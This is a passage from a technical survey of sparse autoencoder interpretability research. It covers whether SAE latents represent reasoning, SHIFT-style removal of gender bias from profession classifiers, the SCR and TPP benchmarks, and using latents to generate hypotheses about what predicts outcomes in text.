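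A more serious problem is that Gemini decided what counts as reasoning, since it both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. One of its texts "without reasoning" begins "To critique this novel effectively, I need to formulate a structured approach", which many readers would call planning. The paraphrases can also change more than wording. In the sticker problem, the original includes a decision about which operation to use, while the paraphrase contains only the calculation. The latent did not activate on the paraphrase, which is correct if it represents deciding what to do next.

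Ma and colleagues also did not put a dense probe through the same tests as a positive control, so it is unclear whether any direction in these models could have passed. If a probe had passed, the SAE or the selection rule would be at fault. If it had failed too, the models might have no single direction for reasoning, or the criteria might be too strict for any linear detector.

One piece of evidence for the conclusion doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. On the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for the mathematics problems and the top 100 for the general questions shared only 11 to 32. If these latents represented reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped more, though some of the difference may come from subject matter.

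The tests also covered only single latents, so information about reasoning could still be spread over many. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) gives some evidence against this for ordinary SAEs. It reports results for small neural networks trained to predict properties of a reasoning step, such as its correctness, from a token-level SAE's latents. For most properties, the networks did about as well as simple statistical baselines, even when a transformer combined the latents from every token in the step. However, the token-level SAE was included as a comparison for a rival design that encodes whole steps.

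Ma and colleagues did not test the 46 latents that Galichin and colleagues picked by hand. They used the same SAE but chose latents by Cohen's d. The 46 came from a rule based on ten words, which is a reason to be suspicious of them, but the rule also required activity around several different words, and a person then read the examples.

### What steering adds

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with the top three latents from layer 22, adding each decoder direction at twice the latent's highest value. They measured accuracy on the AIME and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

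| Latent | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes the changes as minimal, which is true only for the third latent. Steering with the other two lowered GPQA accuracy to well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Strong steering in almost any direction could cause that. The experiment tested only three latents at one strength, so it provides little evidence about whether the model uses these latents to reason.

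Ma and colleagues give steering results little weight, whether positive or negative, because simply making a model write "wait" more often can raise its scores. Lin and colleagues found that the DeepSeek model answered 86.5% of MATH-500 problems correctly without steering, 90.4% when steered with a latent chosen by ReasonScore, and 90.1% when steered with a large random set of latents. The comparison is not exact, because they steered the random latents more weakly but all at once. Still, a gain of this size after steering is not good evidence that a latent represents reasoning.

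*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence. In six models, steering one or a few latents produced step-by-step reasoning even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Accuracy approached that of ordinary step-by-step prompting, and the outputs were shorter. Suppressing the latents lowered accuracy when the prompt did ask for reasoning. The paper concludes that the latents are specific to reasoning rather than formatting, but does not claim that they are isolated mechanisms.

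Both these findings and those of Ma and colleagues could be true, because a latent may help start a reasoning trace without being a good detector of reasoning in text. In earlier examples, too, a latent could match a target in one sense, causal or predictive, but not the other.

### Later tests of context

Some later studies have found latents that depend on more than a few words. *IRDS* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for reasoning models, uses a simpler check from Ma and colleagues, which measures the share of a latent's total activation that comes from its top tokens. For the 20 latents that best separated preferred from rejected training examples in Qwen3-4B, the top 50 tokens supplied at most 1%. In Ma and colleagues' main configurations, the top 30 tokens supplied 40–71% on average.

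A low share doesn't guarantee that a latent will pass the insertion test. The 40% figure comes from layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, where insertion still activated 90 of the 100 latents. A latent can fire on many tokens and still respond strongly to a few of them.

Lin and colleagues measured context dependence more directly. For each latent, they calculated how much a small change to each earlier token would change its activation, and converted the results into shares. Nonlocality is the entropy of these shares. It is 0 bits if one token has all the influence and 7 bits if 128 tokens have equal influence. On layer 19 of the DeepSeek model, it averaged 4.68 bits for context-dependent latents and 4.38 for those with a large insertion effect. In a random pair with one latent from each group, the context-dependent one has the higher nonlocality 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer and SAE.

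They also improved the paraphrase test by adding a control with shuffled words. Suppose a latent's activation is 10 on the original text, 0 on an unrelated text, 6 on a paraphrase and 3 on the original words in random order. It retains 60% of its activation on the paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but changes the words, and 30% on the shuffled text, which keeps the words but not their order. Its score is therefore 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Latents with higher nonlocality tended to have higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.27). The median score also rose steadily from the latents most affected by insertion to those least affected.

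Latents therefore depend on wording to different degrees, which a pass-or-fail judgement doesn't show. But a latent that uses a lot of context may not be tracking reasoning, since topic and style also depend on many words.

The comparison text also affects which latents are selected. Reasoning traces differ from web pages in many ways, so a rule that compares the two can select latents that track surface properties. Comparing good traces with bad ones avoids some of these properties but introduces others. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) reports that selected latents clearly separated good traces from bad ones in Llama-3.1-8B. However, 99% of the good traces had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones, and the paper attributes much of the difference to whether the solution was complete.

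Wang and colleagues compared each kind of reasoning with the other kinds and with ordinary text. For backtracking, their rule lowered a latent's score by its highest firing rate on ordinary text or any other kind of reasoning, such as planning or induction, so a latent for general reasoning style would score poorly. The rule selected the Mean-Chunk latent that still detected most backtracking passages without their cue words, which is the clearest case so far of a latent working after such a change in wording. It also selected the two token-level latents that detected almost none of those passages, so the better comparison did not by itself ensure that a latent could detect backtracking without cue words.

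## Gender and profession in biographies

Marks's proposal that people should choose which latents a classifier may use comes from an experiment with short professional biographies. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to predict profession from data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender therefore predicted the labels perfectly, and nothing in the data showed that the classifier shouldn't learn it. They used SAEs to remove gender from the classifier. A set of latents matches the target here if ablating it stops the classifier from relying on gender but leaves its information about profession intact.

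### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call their method SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Their classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. They had SAEs for the token embeddings and for several points in each layer. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the biased training data, and keep the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents.
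2. Have a person judge whether each latent is relevant to profession, using the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including latents that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still ablated.

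They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. One baseline, concept bottleneck probing, classifies a text by how similar its activation is to the activations of a list of concepts. Two other baselines used the balanced set's gender labels to choose the 55 latents or 55 neurons that mattered most for predicting gender.

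| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) | Female professors and male nurses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 91.1 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 52.3 |
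| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.6 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as a match for a man and "nurse" as a match for a woman. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. For a female professor or a male nurse, every answer matches either profession or gender, but not both. Profession accuracy on these two groups is therefore 50% plus overall profession accuracy minus gender accuracy, as shown in the last column.

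The original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of the time on female professors and male nurses. SHIFT reduced this gap to 8 points, and retraining reduced it to 4. The classifier did not go back to relying on gender during retraining, even though gender still predicted profession in the training data.

Choosing latents by human judgement worked as well on average as choosing them with gender labels, and better on the worst group. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons because hardly any were interpretable.

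### Selecting latents by attribution

Ablating every latent separately would take one run of the model per latent. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the gradient g, which describes how an output changes when the activation changes slightly. If latent i has value fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, the estimated effect of changing its value to v is

(v − fᵢ) × (g · dᵢ)

For ablation, v is 0. If the output is the score of a linear classifier on the same activation, g is just the classifier's weight vector w, and the estimate is exact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, use this case to rank latents over a whole dataset:

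attributionᵢ = (mean of fᵢ on positives − mean of fᵢ on negatives) × (w · dᵢ)

The first factor is the quantity that the mean-difference rule uses. The second is how much the classifier's score changes per unit of the latent. In this made-up example, nurses are the positive class.

| Latent | Difference in means | w · dᵢ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "she" and "her" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: hospitals | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
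| C: "he" and "his" | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |

The mean-difference rule ranks B first and C last. Attribution ranks A first, then C, then B. Latent B separates the two classes, but its decoder direction is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights, so ablating it would barely change the score. The mean-difference rule can therefore select latents that distinguish the classes but that the classifier barely uses, whereas attribution finds the ones it does use. Neither method shows whether a latent concerns gender or profession, which is why SHIFT also needs a judge.

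The estimate can be poor when the output is not linear. Suppose a biography has a score of 6, all from one latent, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 99.8%. Ablating that latent lowers the score to 0 and raises the classifier's loss by 0.69. But the loss is almost flat at a score of 6, so the formula gives a rise of only 0.015. Marks and colleagues found that the simple formula underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the latent's value and zero, which would give an estimate of 0.85 in this example.

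Attribution can also select latents without labels. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, multiply each latent's value by the gradient of the model's next-token loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total attribution, then train a new SAE around that set. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained in the core. These latents matter for predicting text in general, so finding latents for gender would require the gradient of a different output, such as a classifier's score.

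### Deleting the gendered words

Biographies reveal gender largely through a few words, such as "she" and "Mr". A blog post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, reports that these words account for much of SHIFT's success. Of the 55 ablated latents, 10 came from the SAE on the embeddings, which contain no information about context. Ablating only those 10 gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were ablated.

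The post also describes a baseline that needs no SAE, in which a new probe is trained on the biased set after pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the biographies. On layer 1, the probe had an accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, its accuracy was only 86.5%, so the baseline matched SHIFT only on a different layer. But a probe on another model's embeddings reached 92.7% accuracy after the same deletion, so the task requires little understanding of context.

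A commenter on the blog post accepts the main criticism but separates whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT did work as intended, because the ablations removed enough information to change what the classifier learned. But if it worked only because it was equivalent to deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever word deletion fails. The commenter sees the results without embedding latents as very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally.

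The reply also points out that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person has to know about a correlation before deleting the words behind it. The biographies don't test this advantage, because Marks and colleagues created the correlation themselves.

### Two automatic tests

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test for comparing SAEs, called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). They train a classifier on biased data, ablate a fixed number of latents, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns:

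SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended target − accuracy before)

SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The researchers replaced the human judge with a language model in one version. In the other, they trained a second probe on the gender labels and ablated the latents with the largest attribution for that probe. The second version is faster, but it uses the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. It tests whether an SAE has a small set of latents for gender, but not whether a person could recognise them.

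The classifier also doesn't always learn the unwanted signal. On Gemma-2-2B, it relied mainly on profession even though gender was just as predictive. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task, removing profession to improve gender prediction. For professors and nurses, the best result raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. The reversed task still tests whether latents separate the two concepts, but it doesn't demonstrate bias removal.

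Their other test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), doesn't need two labels that coincide. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist. It then ablates the latents with the highest attribution for one class and measures the effect on every probe:

TPP = average drop in accuracy for the class's own probe − average drop for the other probes

If ablating the accountant latents lowers the accountant probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, that class contributes 0.23 to the score. A high score requires latents that cover most of one class and little of the other classes.

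### Reconstruction and concept removal

*SAEBench* includes SCR and TPP among its eight measures and reports results for more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Its version of SCR selects latents with a probe for the unwanted signal, and the main results come from ablating 20 latents. It uses four pairs of professions, where the unwanted signal is gender, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where it is the reviewer's sentiment.

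Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better SCR and TPP scores. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs were best at preserving the model's predictions. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven types on that measure but generally did best on SCR and TPP at the usual sparsity levels. Increasing the width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every type but lowered SCR for most of them, though it generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs showed no SCR advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

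In his later audit of the suite, Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data and compared them with a perfect SAE that had the true feature directions and values. When 10 latents were ablated, 11 of the 35 scored higher on SCR than the perfect SAE. SCR's rank correlation with recovery of the true directions was 0.65 when 10 latents were ablated, but −0.31 for 50 and −0.64 for 500. For TPP with 10 latents, the correlation was about zero.

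He found similar problems on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 ablated latents, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better. TPP was also noisy. With 50 ablated latents, one SAE averaged 0.094, but two single-run scores would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable.

These problems weaken the evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to quality, because SCR may be wrong when the two disagree. They matter less to someone who only wants to remove gender from a classifier, since SCR measures that task directly. The first-letter experiments, which used neither test, also support the case for Matryoshka SAEs.

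### Aligned training

In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder weights can point in a very different direction from its decoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measure this in *Aligned Training* with an alignment score, the dot product wᵢ · dᵢ of the encoder weights and decoder direction. A score of 1 means that adding dᵢ to the activation raises the latent's pre-ReLU value by 1. In the SAEs they examined, many latents scored near 1, but a substantial share scored near 0. Latents with higher scores were more likely to reappear in a second SAE (correlation 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (correlation 0.32).

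Aligned training gives every latent a score of 1. It learns a free vector aᵢ and computes the encoder weights from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + [(1 − aᵢ · dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²] dᵢ

If dᵢ = (1, 0) and aᵢ = (0.5, 2), the encoder weights become (1, 2). The formula changes only the part of aᵢ along the decoder direction.

Aligned SAEs had better reconstruction than ordinary SAEs on both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and almost all of their latents fired. The effect on SCR was less consistent. With about 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs did slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs did increasingly better above that. Because a higher L0 means that an SAE is less selective, the Gemma result is evidence against Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective. The low-L0 results on Gemma are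 another case where better reconstruction did not improve SCR.

Alignment doesn't rule out absorption. In the example with "short", the latent for S has encoder weights s − h and decoder direction s, and the latent for "short" has encoder weights h and decoder direction s + h. Both latents have an alignment score of exactly 1.

### Split latents and misread labels

Splitting gender across many latents can make it hard to remove, even if each latent is easy to understand. Suppose gender contributes 2 points to a classifier's score and profession contributes 1, so the classifier gets every female professor wrong. If one latent carries the whole gender contribution, ablating it corrects these errors. If 50 latents carry 0.04 points each, ablating 20 of them removes only 0.8 points. Gender still contributes 1.2 points, more than profession, so every answer stays wrong and SCR is zero. Accuracy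 would start to improve only when 26 latents were ablated.

*SAEBench* suggests that splitting is why wider SAEs mostly did worse on SCR. Another possible reason is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide SAE, but for several types of SAE the decline persisted when the researchers varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. They did not trace gender through individual latents, so absorption could also be responsible. SAEs trained with class labels reserve latents for each class, which is meant to prevent this problem.

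A person using SHIFT would have to recognise most of those 50 latents, and some would be ambiguous. A latent for maternity nursing, for example, carries information about both gender and profession. Ablating it would remove some of the bias, but also legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse.

Language models make this judgement unreliably. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how strongly each latent related to gender and to profession, from 0 to 4. It often gave related latents a 0, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. They also revised the prompt using 60 examples they labelled by hand. After these changes, the model's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to 72% agreement.

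The effect of a mistake by the judge depends on what it is used to identify. Karvonen and colleagues ablated latents that the judge labeled as unrelated to profession, so missing a link to profession would remove useful information. If they had instead used the judge to find latents related to gender, missing a link would have left the bias in place. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, so its mistakes did not greatly change the comparison between SAEs, though a mistake could still greatly affect a single classifier.

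Some latents respond to two concepts, so no label for them is fully right. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes suppressing such a latent by an amount that depends on its value. For example, if values above 8 occur only in texts about women, but values below 3 occur in texts about both women and men, the method suppresses the high values strongly and the low values only a little.

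### Penalising reliance on unwanted latents

When a classifier is trained after the deletion of unwanted latents, it can still pick up the same information from the rest of the activation. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, therefore add a penalty to the classifier's training loss:

loss = classification error + β Σ |w · dᵢ|

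The sum covers the latents that a language model classified as irrelevant to the task, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers also deleted these latents by subtracting their contributions from the activations. They used Mistral-7B and a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, which they fine-tuned on text from each task.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on detecting toxic messages, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and diagnosing a disease from a conversation with a doctor, but not on biographies. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, averaged over six runs.

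| Method | Toxic messages | Preferred replies | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Best alternative without an SAE | 44.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| Deletion without the penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Deletion with the penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |

Deletion alone made little difference or did slight harm, so the improvement depended on the penalty. The gain on diagnosis is uncertain because the scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 6.1). SHIFT succeeded with deletion alone, perhaps because a few words carried most of the information about gender, so ablating their latents left little for the classifier to relearn.

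The penalty also gives some protection against splitting and misjudged latents. Suppose the judge flags one gender latent and misses another whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first. If the penalty makes the classifier's weights orthogonal to the flagged direction, their cosine similarity with the missed direction can be at most 0.6. But the penalty has no effect on a missed latent whose direction is orthogonal to every flagged one. Wu and colleagues point out that a name such as "Alice" can reveal a person's gender after the gender label is gone. If the judge missed the latent for that name and its direction was orthogonal to the flagged ones, the classifier could still use it.

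## Finding what predicts an outcome in text

A publisher may know which headlines drew the most clicks without knowing which properties of the text predict clicks. SAE latents can serve as candidate properties. The publisher can find the latents that predict clicks, describe what text activates them, and treat each description as a hypothesis to test.

### HypotheSAEs

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this idea into a method called HypotheSAEs. It works as follows:

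1. Convert each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and train a TopK SAE on the embeddings.
2. Train an L1-penalised regression to predict the outcome from all the latents, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights.
3. Show GPT-4o ten texts that activate a latent strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and ask for a property that only the first ten share. Repeat this three times and keep the description that best separates 100 strongly activating texts from 100 weakly activating ones.
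4. Have a smaller language model mark which held-out texts have each of the 20 properties. Then test whether each property predicts the outcome when the other 19 are held constant.

The last step doesn't use the latents, so a latent that misses some cases of its property cannot distort the test. Each SAE can be small because it covers only one kind of text. The SAEs had 288 latents for headlines, 1,024 for restaurant reviews and 4,096 for political speeches.

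The headlines came from Upworthy, a website that showed different visitors different headlines for the same article. The outcome was which of two headlines had the higher click rate. The reviews came from Yelp, and the outcome was the star rating. The speeches came from the US Congress of 2005–07, and the outcome was the speaker's party.

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups similar embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome (AUC for headlines and speeches, share of variance explained for reviews).

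| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

A hypothesis counted as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were significant. If none of the 60 were true, about 0.15 would be significant by chance. Three researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches, and by majority vote found 24 of the 30 from HypotheSAEs helpful.

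Headlines that mentioned photographs or other images got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. For the speeches, an earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the parties, and counts of these phrases gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run raised the AUC to 0.74. The hypotheses can also be more specific than the phrases. For example, the phrase "oil companies" marks Democrats but doesn't show what they say about the companies, while the corresponding hypothesis was that Democrats criticise them.

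### What the SAE contributed

To isolate the effect of the SAE, Movva and colleagues replaced its latents with other units and kept the rest of the method the same. "Fidelity" is the F1 score for how well a unit's description separates texts that activate the unit strongly from texts that activate it weakly.

| Units | Significant hypotheses (of 60) | Average prediction score | Average fidelity |
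|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 45 | 0.717 | 0.84 |
| Single embedding dimensions | 30 | 0.706 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.697 | 0.55 |
| Hidden units of a network trained on the outcome | 27 | 0.699 | 0.64 |

The SAE barely improved prediction, but its units were much easier to describe accurately and gave more distinct hypotheses.

Accurate descriptions matter because the user tests the description rather than the latent. Let S be the average outcome when something is present minus the average when it is absent, ignoring the sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

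|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall as a predictor of when the latent fires. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts without the described property and the share on which the latent doesn't fire. Suppose a latent with S = 0.30 fires on 10% of texts, and its description also applies to 10%, mostly the same ones. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the bound is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the description has an S of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.8, this guaranteed minimum falls to 0.08. Most of the significant headline properties had an S between 0.09 and 0.16, so the bound would guarantee little at these levels of precision and recall, and the held-out test is essential.

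The SAE can also lose information before selection starts. On headlines, a classifier that used all the latents had an AUC 0.08 lower than one that used the original embeddings. A larger SAE did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

A property significantly associated with an outcome doesn't necessarily cause it. Upworthy assigned headlines to visitors at random, so the headlines did cause the differences in clicks, but two headlines usually differ in several ways. Some of the properties may also not predict the outcome in other data. The property most strongly associated with Republicans was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which is used for routine business. Republicans controlled both houses in those years, so the phrase may partly indicate being in the majority party. The held-out speeches couldn't be used to test this because they came from the same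 Congress.

### Selection by correlation and by Lasso

The L1-penalised regression in step 2 is known as the Lasso. For N texts with outcomes y, it chooses the weights βᵢ that minimise

(1/N) Σ (y − Σᵢ βᵢ fᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |βᵢ|

The first sum runs over the texts. A simpler rule is to compute each latent's correlation with the outcome and keep the latents with the strongest correlations. Like the F-statistic, this rule can select two latents for nearly the same property, which then take up two of the 20 places. The Lasso, like the group lasso, tends to keep only one of them, but which one it keeps can depend on chance.

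If two latents are identical, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.2 and 0, 0 and 0.2, or 0.1 and 0.1 all give the same error and the same penalty, so the Lasso can return any of them. Real latents are rarely identical, but a small difference between two similar ones is enough for the Lasso to give one of them a weight of zero.

Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and correlations of 0.30 and 0.29 with the outcome. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 0.3. The Lasso gives the first latent a weight of 0.30 − λ/2 = 0.15. The second latent's remaining correlation with the error is

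0.29 − 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1475

This is below λ/2 = 0.15, so the Lasso gives the second latent a weight of zero. With 1,000 texts, chance alone often produces a difference of 0.01 between two such correlations. Another sample could reverse their order, and the Lasso would then keep the second latent and drop the first.

Dropping one of two similar latents hardly affects prediction, but it makes the explanation incomplete. If one latent responds to videos and the other to film clips, the final list will contain only one of these descriptions, and the absence of the other is not evidence that it is irrelevant. SAEs often split concepts, so such pairs are likely to be common. The Lasso still leaves some overlap. For restaurant reviews, the significant hypotheses included several versions of the complaint that staff were rude.

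### Reasoning traces in ten languages

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) used selection by correlation to look for properties of reasoning traces that predict a correct answer. They studied four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

For each model and language, they cut the traces into chunks of up to 400 words, embedded the chunks, and trained a BatchTopK SAE on the embeddings. They kept the 20 latents whose values correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether the final answer was correct. GPT-4o then described each latent using ten chunks that activated it strongly and ten that did not activate it.

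The researchers also measured 16 properties they had defined in advance, such as the share of steps spent checking earlier work. Most were associated with higher accuracy, but the associations varied in strength between languages and sometimes reversed. Ki and colleagues report that the latents broadly confirmed these patterns and revealed some behaviours missing from their list.

Every chunk inherited the label of its whole trace, so a correct calculation early in a failed attempt counted as an example of failure. Chunks from the same trace also share a label and a problem, so thousands of chunks provide less evidence than as many separate traces would. A correlation with accuracy doesn't show whether a latent represents reasoning or just the wording that usually accompanies it.

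Pooling data across languages can completely hide a property whose effect reverses between them. If planning raises accuracy by 10 points in one language and lowers it by 10 in another, its average effect across equal-sized samples is zero, and neither rule would select it. Ki and colleagues avoided this by analysing each language separately. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) instead changes the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for variables the researcher specifies. The SAE can stay the same because its training does not depend on the selection step.

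### False discoveries

Searching through many latents also produces matches by chance. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 latents unrelated to the outcome, and a researcher keeps every latent with a p-value below 0.01. About 160 of the unrelated latents will pass. If the SAE also has 50 relevant latents and the test detects 40 of them, the researcher keeps about 200 latents, of which about 80% are false discoveries.

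A standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false discovery below 5%, each of the 16,000 latents would need a p-value below about 0.000003, which would exclude many weak but real effects. HypotheSAEs avoids most of this loss by selecting latents on one set of texts and testing only 20 descriptions on another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, proposes keeping a large set of concepts and testing them with statistical methods designed for many variables.

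Rankings without any test are more likely to be distorted by chance. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool for finding out when a text classifier fails. One of its rankings orders latents by the share of their activating texts that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of texts, a latent that fires on just two texts has a 1% chance that both are wrong. Among 1,000 such latents, about ten would top the list by chance. The tool shows how often each latent fires, so users can discount these cases. In a pilot study, five doctoral students generally found the rankings helpful, but some complained that many latents were hard to interpret.

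#### Knockoffs

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a method called model-X knockoffs to SAE latents. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected latents that are irrelevant. Here "irrelevant" means that a latent adds no information about the label once the values of the other latents are known. The method works as follows:

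1. Generate a knockoff for each latent, which is an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but is generated without using the labels.
2. Train an L1-penalised classifier on the latents and knockoffs together.
3. For each latent, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest cutoff t that satisfies the condition below, and select every latent with W of at least t.

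(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

An irrelevant latent is equally likely to have a larger or smaller weight than its knockoff. The number of strongly negative W values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. If 50 latents have a W of at least 0.2 and four have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (4 + 1)/50 = 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.2 is acceptable.

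Enkhbayar tested the method on 4,096 movie reviews labelled as positive or negative, using an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M. The method has to estimate the correlations between all the latents, which requires more texts than latents, so he kept only the 512 with the highest average activation. This filter can discard a latent that rarely activates but predicts sentiment well. The method selected 129 of the 512 at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

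The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar approximated it with a Gaussian distribution, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, and Gaussian knockoffs don't have these properties. A knockoff may therefore be a poor stand-in for an irrelevant latent, and the true rate of false discoveries could be above 10%.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents he examined carry information about sentiment and the other 75% do not. However, his method limits false selections but not missed latents, so the 75% may include some that carry sentiment information. He also interprets strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading latents, although some are expected by chance. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among the rejected ones, but he selected latents by their W, so a large gap was almost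 inevitable. The only accuracy he reports, 77.4%, is on the training data.

Even a perfect knockoff procedure would guard only against latents that predict the label by chance. The punctuation latent that helped identify ChatGPT's texts did predict the label, so it could pass the test and still be useless on texts that end differently.

### Discovering and acting

HypotheSAEs did better than its rivals, while SAE latents mostly lost to dense probes in classification. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) attributes this difference to the kind of task. In classification and steering, the user specifies a concept in advance, such as basketball players, and acts on it, whereas in hypothesis generation the concept is the result. A familiar concept still counts as unknown if the user did not know it was the answer. For example, a publisher may understand surprise but not know that it predicts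 clicks.

They give two reasons why latents do worse when the concept is known. An SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the original activation, so a probe on the latents starts at a disadvantage. Simple alternatives also work well, such as training a dense probe to detect the concept or asking a language model to write about it. A user can't apply these alternatives without knowing the concept, but an SAE can still provide a list of latents short enough to search and precise enough to be informative.

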